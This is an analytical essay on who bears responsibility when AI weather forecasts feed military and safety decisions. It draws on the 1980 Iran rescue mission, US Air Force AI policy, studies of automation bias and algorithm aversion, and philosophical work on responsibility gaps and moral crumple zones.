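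The outcome is also weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. The weather on 6 June was only adequate, and low cloud contributed to bombers missing the beach defences and paratroopers landing far from their targets. Two weeks later, around the alternative date, a severe storm hit the Normandy coast. Nobody could have forecast that storm on 4 June, so Eisenhower deserves no credit for avoiding it.

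### The 1980 hostage rescue

On 24 April 1980, eight US helicopters left an aircraft carrier on a mission to rescue the Americans Iran was holding hostage in Tehran. They were to meet transport planes at a desert site called Desert One, and the plan required at least six working helicopters to continue from there. On the way they flew into clouds of suspended dust. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of a damaged rotor blade, a second turned back in the dust when instruments failed, and a third reached Desert One with a hydraulic fault. With only five usable helicopters, the commanders called off the mission. As the force withdrew, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight servicemen died.

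The U.S. Air Force uses the mission as a warning in its doctrine, drawing on a book by Paul Ryan for its account. The planners excluded forecasters from planning and rehearsals. Intelligence officers with little or no weather training presented the forecasters' briefings to the crews and relayed the crews' feedback to the forecasters. The planners also rejected a proposal to send a weather reconnaissance aircraft ahead, partly for secrecy and partly because they assumed the weather would be good.

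According to this account, nobody briefed the planners on the dust. But the official review, by a group of senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, found that the operation plan's weather annex included a table showing how often suspended dust occurred by place and month. The helicopter pilots didn't know about it. The group concluded that direct contact between forecasters and pilots might well have revealed the problem. The pilot who turned back also said he would have continued if he had known that the sky at Desert One was clear. Americans already at the site could see the sky and could have told him without a better forecast, but the force was keeping radio traffic to a minimum.

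Dust can also reduce the protection that spare helicopters provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the eight helicopters has a 10% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. The chance of losing three or more is 3.8%. If dust raises each helicopter's chance of dropping out to 25%, the chance of losing three or more rises to 32%. A planner who considered only mechanical faults would have thought two spares were enough. In the actual mission, dust directly caused only one of the three losses, but without that loss six helicopters, the number needed, would have been left.

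President Jimmy Carter told the public the next day that "the responsibility is fully my own". His statement settled political responsibility for the mission, and Holloway's group traced how the weather information had failed to reach the pilots. The group criticised the planning but found no culpable neglect. On its evidence, the planners who cut the forecasters off from the crews bear most of the responsibility for the surprise, and the pilots bear none.

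The same failure could recur in another form with computers. A warning in an AI weather model's documentation helps a pilot as little as a table in an annex does. The doctrine encourages "machine-to-machine dissemination" of weather data from cloud storage to users. In 1980 this would have bypassed the intelligence officers, but it could just as easily bypass a forecaster who knows what dust does to a helicopter. The doctrine also calls for weather staff to interpret the data directly for decision makers and users, which becomes more important as the data travel faster.

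### What the Air Force uses and what it plans

The Air Force first used AI in forecasting largely to fill gaps in its observations. *Air Force using AI to improve weather models for military planning* (Air Force Times, 2022) reports that a senior technology official described using it to extrapolate and interpolate where the service had no ground sensors. Global Synthetic Weather Radar, another early success, estimates what a radar would show in places that have none. Such tools could have helped at Khamisiyah, where nearby wind readings were missing. But on a map, an AI estimate can look just like a measurement. If the producer doesn't label it, a forecaster may use it to confirm a forecast that was based on the same estimate.

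In the briefing *USAF Weather Perspective*, Greene (2024), the officer in charge of Air Force Weather's AI strategy, described the adoption of AI as "still in its infancy". He listed a lack of doctrine and guidance, problems of trust and a shortage of experienced people among the main obstacles. The doctrine of September 2025 adds little guidance on AI. Its short box on AI states that the 16th Weather Squadron "prototypes and operates" AI software. Some AI tools are therefore in operational use, but the box doesn't name them or give their error rates. Elsewhere, the doctrine describes prediction as the work of physics-based models and human judgement, with AI making it faster and more accurate.

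Albon (2025) reported in *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future* that Air Force Weather had contracted with Amazon for cloud services, had moved its high-performance computing to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and expected to finish the move to the cloud in 2026. It was processing about 80 terabytes of data a day and receiving some 30 million requests a month from users on classified networks, far more than forecasters could answer in person.

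Much of the data comes from commercial firms and NOAA, so a forecast from one of NOAA's AI weather models could reach a military planner without the Air Force deciding to adopt such a model. Public documents don't show how often this happens.

Individual airmen are also building tools. Senior Airman Tyler Jornov, a weather specialist, developed an AI-driven tool for analysing weather data and presented it to leaders of Air Combat Command in March 2026 (Bowman, 2026). Bowman reports in *Generating Excellence* that it cut more than 85 hours of work to minutes. The tool gathers and analyses data and is not a forecast model, but a mistake in it could still affect a forecast. The command's new AI division, which helped to produce the tool, is responsible for both speeding up the adoption of AI and validating tools for operational use. If the division validates this tool, that approval will not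 be independent.

Six computer science students at Louisiana State University Shreveport built another tool, an app based on DeepMind's GraphCast, to help Air Force Global Strike Command with forecasts three to ten days ahead. The command operates the service's bombers and nuclear missiles, but the university does not describe any missions that used the app. The app shows the AI forecast beside those of numerical models, which is a sensible safeguard because GraphCast tends to make storms too weak. GraphCast doesn't predict dust or visibility, so it could not have given a direct warning of the conditions in Iran in 1980.

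Some of the most striking results are still at the research stage. Lichtenhan (2024) reported in *SECAF PhD Fellowship program leads to groundbreaking research in AI weather forecasting* that an Air Force captain, P. Trent Vonich, and his adviser found that adjusting the initial data can give an AI model a nearly perfect ten-day forecast. The method uses much the same mathematics as the attack on GenCast, but chooses the small change δ to minimize the error. It requires y, the weather that followed, so forecasters can't use it to predict next week's weather, but it can show researchers how much of a forecast error came from the initial data.

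China has strong AI weather models, such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather, but little is publicly known about how Chinese forces use them in operations.

The doctrine already has a cautious procedure for introducing a new forecasting method. When weather staff develop a local rule of thumb, it counts as experimental until they have used it alongside other tools for at least one season. This is still a modest test, because by the rule of three, 90 daily forecasts without a serious error show only that the error rate is probably below 3.3%, and a single season may not include the weather that matters most. The doctrine does not specify whether the requirement also applies to AI tools.

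### Which rules cover a forecast

US policy on military AI mostly concerns weapons, and a weather forecast is not a weapon. Four documents might still apply when an AI forecast feeds into a plan for an air strike:

| Document | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles for AI (2020) | No public withdrawal, but later policy gives them less weight | Yes, in general terms |
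| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | President ordered a rewrite, and no new text appears to be public | Only if the forecast is part of how a weapon works |
| Air Force AI strategy (2026) | Current, with details still to come | Yes, without mentioning weather |
| National security memorandum on AI (2026) | Current | Yes, in general terms |

The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, adopted five principles in 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply in and out of combat, so they cover an AI weather model. Under the responsibility principle, people remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Traceability is the hardest to satisfy here, because it requires the people involved to understand the system well enough for their role. A forecaster may need to know that a model makes storms too weak, while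 a commander may only need to know that the forecaster has allowed for it. The principles don't specify how much understanding is enough.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not ban any particular weapon. The 2023 revision added ethical principles for new weapons programmes and a flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials, changes that Breaking Defense described as helpful clarifications.

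Whether the directive covers a forecast depends on how the forecast is used. If a planner reads it and chooses Tuesday for a strike, the directive doesn't apply, because no weapon has used the forecast. The directive also doesn't apply if a decision-support tool recommends Tuesday and the planner agrees, even though the tool has done most of the analysis. If a missile uses the forecast to choose its own target, the forecast is an input to an autonomous weapon, and testing the weapon properly includes testing it with wrong forecasts. This third use is the rarest and has the strictest rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes a wider gap in the directive, which doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI.

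President Donald Trump ordered the rewrite in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The memorandum aims to preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Commanders at every level "remain personally accountable", according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), but in context this refers to bans on using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unauthorised surveillance. It doesn't make a commander personally accountable for a wrong forecast. The memorandum is also not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, even though the Commerce Department includes NOAA, which supplies much of the Air Force's weather data.

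The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) comes closest to naming someone responsible. It gives "Mission Owners" decision authority within their areas and says later guidance will include "decision-rights matrices", tables of who decides what. For the helicopter landing, the Mission Owner might be the 557th Weather Wing, which runs the models, or the unit that uses the forecast. Nobody outside the Air Force can tell which until it publishes the tables, and an Army division isn't part of the Air Force.

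The strategy also shifts the Air Force's data and AI board from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal", and it asks testers for enough evidence to support a rapid fielding decision instead of "an exhaustive checklist". It still calls for continuous checks in proportion to the mission's risk and keeps all legal requirements, though it mentions neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09. Speed can be justified in war, when a late tool may lead to more deaths than an imperfect one. But a short test of weather forecasts is most likely to miss the rare and dangerous errors, because they take longest to find.

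It also tells the Air Force to prefer vendors whose models it may use for any lawful purpose. This follows a department-wide policy of January 2026, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Permission to use a model isn't evidence that it works. A developer that warns that its model can't resolve winds in a mountain valley isn't restricting the Air Force's use of it, and a planner who ignored the warning would be at fault for any error the developer had warned about.

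The Pentagon has little capacity to check its own use of AI. In 2022 it chose an office to oversee the responsible use of AI across the department, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, an article on a GAO audit.

### Does "the commander decides" settle it?

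The division commander is responsible for the order because she chooses whether the helicopters fly, and nobody else can accept the risk to the soldiers on her behalf. Her responsibility for the order does not settle who is responsible for the 30% figure.

The commander can't examine an AI weather model, but she couldn't examine a numerical one either, and Eisenhower couldn't assess his forecasters' methods. She can fairly be expected to do what he did, which was to find out how the source had performed, ask how sure the forecaster was, and ask whether anyone disagreed. In the Kaiserslautern American's *Forecasting the Mission*, forecasters at Ramstein Air Base in Germany said that disagreement between models is the stressful part of their job, because they still have to make the best call they can. If the weather officer hides that disagreement, the commander accepts more risk than she knows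 about, and the weather officer is responsible for the additional risk.

The commander's questions help only if somebody has the answers. Suppose the wing replaced its AI model last month and has no record of how well the new version predicts dust. The weather officer can honestly report only that the 30% is untested. If the commander hears this and goes ahead, she has accepted the uncertainty. If the wing never told the weather officer about the change, the wing is responsible, even if the commander later says the decision was hers. Experiments on military users' trust in AI have begun to test whether people in her position would question a forecast that an AI presents with confidence.

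Sharing a forecast creates a harder problem. The doctrine's principle of "one operation, one forecast" has a good purpose: an attack would fall apart if the bomber crews planned for clear skies and the helicopter crews for fog. But it also means that one error can reach every plan at once. Suppose five units each plan a mission that will fail if there is dust, and the chance of dust is 10% for each:

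| | Dust strikes each site independently | One dust cloud covers all five sites or none |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one mission fails | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.001% | 10% |

Each unit's commander sees the same 10% risk in both cases and may be right to accept it, but losing all five missions is 10,000 times more likely in the second case. If the operation can survive one failure but not five, the commanders have together accepted a risk that none of them was entitled to accept, perhaps without noticing. A backup landing site that relies on the same forecast doesn't help much either.

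Only someone above the five units can take responsibility for that risk. In a joint operation, that is the joint force commander. The joint meteorological and oceanographic officer, who advises the commander and coordinates weather support across the force, is best placed to point out the risk. The officer could keep a single shared forecast and still reveal the danger by using a shared ensemble. If planners test all five missions against each of 31 members and find that all five are grounded in the same three, they can estimate about a 10% chance of losing every mission. The plans serve as backups for one another if different missions are grounded in different members. The officer should also check the result against a different kind of model, in case the members share an error.

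Someone reviewing a decision afterwards needs to know which forecast each unit used, which model version produced it and what the weather officer told the commander. The doctrine requires weather staff to archive planning and execution data, though it doesn't mention model versions. These records matter more in the armed forces than in most workplaces, because US service members generally can't sue the government over injuries in the course of duty. If the military doesn't investigate a wrong forecast, there may be no other inquiry in which anyone has to explain it.

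## How forecasters and decision makers handle a wrong model

Anyone who checks a model's forecast can err by leaving a bad forecast alone or by changing a good one. Forecasters improve on the model only if the errors they remove matter more than the errors they add. Weather services have measured for decades whether their forecasters do this, mostly with numerical models, and psychologists have studied both mistakes in people who take advice from computers.

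### When forecasters change the model's output

Forecasters have a good record against a single numerical model. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, checked two decades of forecasts from the US centre that predicts rain and temperature nationwide. Its forecasters improved on the two main US models by 20–40%, and on ECMWF's model by 5–15%, in day-ahead forecasts of at least an inch (25 mm) of rain in 24 hours. They improved forecasts of extreme rain most at short lead times. They also improved on automated forecasts of maximum temperature several days ahead, and generally gained most when they changed the forecast by 8°F (4.4°C) or more.

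The forecasters did not beat the best automated product, an ensemble that software had corrected for known biases and adjusted to local detail. Much of their advantage over the raw models may therefore have come from fixing systematic errors, which software can also fix.

The National Weather Service has since built a product of this kind, the National Blend of Models. In the agency's tests, early versions scored about as well at weather stations as its staff's forecasts. Sims, Young and colleagues (2020), in *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events*, caution that the blend does well over long periods but may not be the best guidance for an individual event. Forecasters therefore have the most to add on unusual days, when they also have the fewest similar cases to learn from.

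AI weather models are even harder for forecasters to improve on. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, forecasters would have predicted storm tracks up to four days ahead more accurately, on average, by copying DeepMind's model, but they couldn't have known that because the model was new. By 2026 they had a season's results, so a forecaster who departs from the model now needs a stronger reason, or a reason other than accuracy, such as keeping evacuation plans steady.

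### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's Western Region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that forecasters were turning into messengers. He used the term "meteorological cancer" for the practice of accepting the computer's forecast, putting it into words and going home without using any knowledge of meteorology.

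He put part of the blame on managers, who usually criticised forecasters for departing from the computer's guidance when they were wrong but seldom praised them when they were right. Under that system, forecasters protect themselves by following the computer even when they think it is wrong. A review board that asks only why someone overruled the model creates the same incentive.

Snellman's region tried to reverse the incentive. From December 1975, it sent its offices a weekly ranking of how much each office's rain forecasts improved on the automated guidance, measured by Brier score. That winter the region's forecasters issued their best rain probabilities up to then. The result covers one season and has no comparison group, so the weather may have contributed, but it suggests that forecasters can improve more on the guidance when someone notices their improvements.

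The region also compared forecasts for 16 airports between March and September 1976. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the cloud ceilings below 1,000 feet (300 m), while the automated guidance predicted 11%. For visibility below 3 miles (5 km), the figures were about a third and 13%. Yet the two sets of forecasts scored about the same under the agency's official system. Managers who relied on that score could have removed the forecasters without noticing that the forecasters caught more than twice as many low ceilings as the guidance did.

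Snellman also argued that forecasters lose their skill if they don't use it. He wrote that asking them to accept automated guidance until a crisis is like asking an athlete to perform in a big game without practising. His argument is plausible, but he had no measurements of the same forecasters before and after years of automation. Environment Canada's Project Phoenix later found that relying too heavily on model data can make a forecast worse, but this doesn't prove that skill fades. If it does fade, a weather service that gave its forecasters no practice would share the blame when they failed to catch an error.

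### How forecasters judge AI models

Much of the research on forecasters and AI comes from AI2ES, an institute for trustworthy AI in weather and climate funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers use NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters and scientists try out new tools each spring.

In 2024, testbed participants compared seven-day forecasts from three AI models with those from the GFS, NOAA's main numerical model. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) reports that they rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the leading AI model, best on 4. They rated the GFS best more often than it scored best on objective measures, probably because its maps show more realistic detail. This preference can mislead, because a more detailed map isn't necessarily more accurate.

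The next year's results were more favourable to AI. Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, hid the names of the models from participants. Among forecasts that started from the GFS analysis, participants rated every AI model above the GFS except Aurora, whose maps were very smooth. Pangu-Weather, which had scored below the GFS in 2024, was rated highest in this group. If participants could see the names in 2024, hiding them may explain part of the change, but the participants and the weather also differed.

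In both years, participants compared the forecasts with an analysis of the weather that occurred. They showed that they could rank models in hindsight, which is easier than spotting a wrong forecast in time to correct it.

The German weather service gave its forecasters practice closer to the real task. According to *AICON* (2026), a paper on the service's AI weather model, the forecasters compared the model with others almost daily before it went into operation. They judged its rain forecasts as good as those of the service's numerical model, but noticed that it underestimated the heaviest rain in a few extreme situations, as other models also did. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but forecasters who have seen a model underestimate heavy rain know to look for that error again.

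McGovern describes trust as developing in a similar way, from a first look at a tool, then to testing it outside operations, and then to watching it in real time. Updates such as NOAA's replacement of the first AIGFS interrupt this process.

Forecasters don't seem to reject AI on principle. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between 2021 and 2023 about experimental tools for severe storms and coastal fog. The interviewers told 17 forecasters from the start that the tools used AI and told the other 12 only at the end. Knowing from the start did not hurt forecasters' opinions of the tools, and it made some of them more enthusiastic. Many worried that AI might replace them. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* reports a 2021 survey of 133 testbed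 participants, which also found few differences in how they evaluated machine-learning and traditional products. But both studies recorded opinions, not what forecasters did, and a forecaster who worries about over-reliance in an interview may still rely on the model during a busy night shift.

The public is more sceptical. In a Met Office survey of 6,000 UK adults, 11% were very confident in AI forecasts and 30% in traditional methods, according to TechRadar's *most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024) warn in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* that people may ignore or misunderstand AI-based warnings if they don't trust AI. So even if an official correctly orders an evacuation based on a good AI forecast, residents might not leave.

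### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It leads to errors of commission, such as when an official evacuates the wrong town because a plume map shows the release heading there, despite contrary sensor readings. It also leads to errors of omission, such as when a forecaster overlooks a storm on the radar because the software raised no alarm.

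Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm in favour of human judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. People are especially prone to it after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

In a founding experiment on automation bias, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

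Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people were less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it perform. Participants could earn money for accurate predictions, for example of how well business students would do, and chose between the model's predictions and a human's. In the first experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many rejected it even after seeing it outperform the human.

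The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants saw the model's mistakes before they chose, while Skitka's students had to discover the aid's mistakes for themselves. Weather forecasters see models fail every week, so they may be more prone to algorithm aversion. A launch director or commander who rarely sees the raw forecasts may be more prone to automation bias.

Military accidents have involved both trusting a system too much and rejecting its correct output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air-defence system, and a habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is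 Human in Judgment?*.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

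The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from almost anyone, so many of the changes may have been sensible.

In 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. (The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%,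 also count rounds with correct advice in the total.)

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. For the civilians, the description made almost no difference. A forecaster who tells a commander how much testing a model has had may therefore influence how much the commander relies on it.

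The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The trial counts make this doubtful. The analysis was supposed to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, almost as many as the total expected number of easier trials with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with advice). It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

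The finding on automation bias is sounder, though it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI than the civilians, and took part three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as cadets missing a danger that the AI didn't flag.

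### Probabilities or a single number

A decision maker who receives only a single forecast has to guess how much to trust it. In three experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested whether probabilities help. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty for ice. Some received only a forecast of the overnight low temperature, and others were also told how uncertain it was.

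Participants who were told the uncertainty in the forecast made better decisions overall. They were more likely to salt the roads when it was worth the money and less likely to when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants given only a single number became reluctant to act on them. Uncertainty information reduced this effect, perhaps because a forecast of a 30% chance of ice doesn't seem wrong when the night turns out warm.

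These were not AI forecasts, and no lives were at stake. But the results suggest that a forecaster who reports a 30% chance of ice as "no ice" hides the risk and makes algorithm aversion more likely. The benefit of reporting the probability depends on calibration, since a manager who trusts an overconfident model's probabilities will make confident mistakes.

### When half the errors are caught

Suppose a model makes 10,000 forecasts of whether conditions will be dangerous, and 2% of them are wrong. A forecaster catches half of those errors but also overrides 1% of the correct forecasts.

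The model makes 200 errors, and the forecaster corrects 100 of them. But the forecaster also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct forecasts, which adds 98 errors. The total falls only from 200 to 198, and accuracy rises from 98.00% to 98.02%, so by this measure the forecaster's work has almost no value.

Now suppose that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Conditions are dangerous in 300 of the 10,000 cases, and the model's errors consist of 100 misses and 100 false alarms. The forecaster corrects 50 of each. The result then depends on which correct forecasts they override:

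| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 98.00% | 10,100 |
| Forecaster overrides 1% of correct warnings and 1% of correct all-clears | 52 | 146 | 98.02% | 5,346 |
| All 98 mistaken overrides cancel correct warnings | 148 | 50 | 98.02% | 14,850 |

The two forecasters are equally accurate, but one cuts the loss by 47% and the other raises it by 47%. The last row is an extreme case, but the forecaster starts to do more harm than good after cancelling just over 50 of the model's 200 correct warnings.

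A service that wants to know whether its forecasters help should therefore count the warnings they add separately from the warnings they cancel. At these costs, the cost-loss rule justifies adding a warning when the chance of danger is above about 1%, and cancelling one only when the chance is below that. The launch rules at Cape Canaveral are similarly asymmetric. Weather officers can report a hazard that the criteria don't cover, but they can't declare conditions safe when a criterion is violated.

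### Trained crews and rare errors

In a real operation, nobody knows in advance that the forecaster catches half the errors. With a 2% error rate, 500 forecasts contain about ten errors. If the forecaster catches five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 19% to 81%. With one forecast per launch, a launch site would need many years to collect even that much evidence.

Experimenters deliberately make errors common. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A forecaster whose model is right 98% of the time has far less reason to stay alert. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. The experiments may therefore understate the danger with a good AI weather model. A service could replay past failures in a simulator, but a crew that expects errors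 will probably look harder for them.

Launch crews might also handle a wrong model better than the cadets did, because they have years of training, several instruments and hours to talk to each other, while the cadets worked alone and had seconds to decide. The stakes differ too. The cadets received a small course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered, whereas a crew's mistake could destroy a rocket. Fear of that might make a crew more careful, or it might make them reluctant to overrule a model that their managers trust.

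Some failures to catch an error come from procedures rather than bias. If standing procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies, Kahn and colleagues attribute the failure to the senior leaders responsible for those procedures, not to the operator who followed them.

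## When a human overseer can fairly be held responsible

Senior leaders may be to blame for a bad procedure, but that doesn't automatically excuse the person who followed it. Much depends on what that person knew and could have done, as in the following invented case.

A crew is about to transfer toxic rocket propellant near a town. The safety officer will stop the transfer if the chance of the wind turning towards the town is above 5%. An AI weather model puts the chance at 1%. The forecaster on duty doubts this because he sees showers on the radar that could shift the wind. He has four minutes to override the model before the forecast goes out, and he must justify any override in writing. He lets the 1% stand. A hose leaks, the wind turns, and the gas injures people in the town. A review later finds that the wind turns one time in ten in such conditions, so the forecast should have been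 10%.

### The conditions for responsibility

Theories of moral responsibility usually set two conditions: the person must have had causal influence over the outcome and must have known enough about the situation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a fuller list for people who oversee AI systems:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
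- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what to do about a risk.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who meets all four is also effective. Therefore, an employer who puts a well-meaning person in a job where oversight can't work has no grounds to blame that person when it fails.

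Although the forecaster did not produce the 1%, he had causal power if he could have changed it in time. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an unattractive option from a "pseudo-option", which only seems to make a difference, like a broken stop button. If he can write the justification in three minutes, or submit it the next day, the override is unattractive but real. If the justification takes six minutes and he must finish it before overriding, the override is a pseudo-option, and he isn't responsible for failing to use it.

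It is harder to say whether the forecaster knew enough, because he had only a doubt. In the earlier example of 10,000 forecasts, about half of the forecaster's changes were right. If this forecaster has a similar record, the true risk is about equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The average is 5.5%, above the safety officer's limit. He needed to know how often his doubts turn out to be right, but he didn't need to be sure that the model was wrong. If the weather service never kept a record of this, it is partly to blame for his ignorance. Seeing the model's 1% first may also have lowered his own estimate, which is why some researchers suggest showing overseers the output only after they have formed their own view.

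Overseers have self-control if they are alert and free to decide. They may lack it if they have not slept or if their job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.

If he kept quiet to avoid the paperwork, his intentions did not fit the role, and he was responsible but not an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring people to report every override can have this result, because those who expect to lack a good explanation may not override the output. The managers who required a justification for overriding a forecast, but none for accepting a doubtful one, share responsibility for his silence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying, though designers may not be able to prevent conflicts of interest.

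### The responsibility gap

With machines that learn, perhaps nobody meets the conditions. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), says that people who use an ordinary machine according to its manual accept responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as the manual describes. He then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from the ground it crosses and drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the vehicle's route depended on data it had collected after landing, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

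This argument only partly fits AI weather models. A model such as NOAA's AIGFS changes only when the agency releases a new version, so testers can look for its errors before anyone relies on it. But Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do. A forecaster with four minutes can't check a global model's calculations, although he can look at the local radar.

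A weather service that knows a model's error rate and uses the model anyway has accepted that rate. Matthias argues that knowing a machine's error rate is not enough to make its operators responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That standard is too strict for forecasting, since forecasters have always been held responsible for probabilities and nobody can fairly demand a guarantee from them.

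Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, goes further and argues that it is wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers could not predict its choice, and may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people. The commander did not control that choice. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that none of them can fairly be held responsible.

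Sparrow doesn't think this applies to the autonomous weapons of his time. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. An AI weather model is closer to artillery than to his imagined robot, because it has no aims of its own. But he raises a case even closer to forecasting, in which a fighter pilot relies on an AI system to tell enemies from friends. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the system is wrong, and leaves the question open.

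Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts responses to such arguments into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that the gap exists, some accept it but see little cause for concern, and some think it is a serious problem. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* belongs to the first group. It treats moral responsibility as a flexible process and rejects the assumption that technology opens a gap in it.

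On a practical version of the no-gap view, whoever deploys a system remains answerable for it. The weather service chose the model, set the four-minute deadline and wrote the override rule, so it owes the injured people an explanation whether or not anyone could have predicted this particular error. This is a good reply to the claim that they have nobody to turn to. It doesn't show that somebody always deserves blame, because a service that tested its model thoroughly may still miss an error that no reasonable test would have found.

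Another reply to Sparrow is that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. Like Eisenhower's note before D-Day, such an agreement settles who takes the blame without establishing who could have prevented the error.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, which belongs to the second group, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. That may be true when every option does serious harm, but not for the propellant transfer, which the safety officer could simply have postponed.

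### The moral crumple zone

Someone may be blamed even when nobody deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The person closest to the system takes the blame despite having barely controlled it, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.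 Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but those on this plane had not yet been replaced. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

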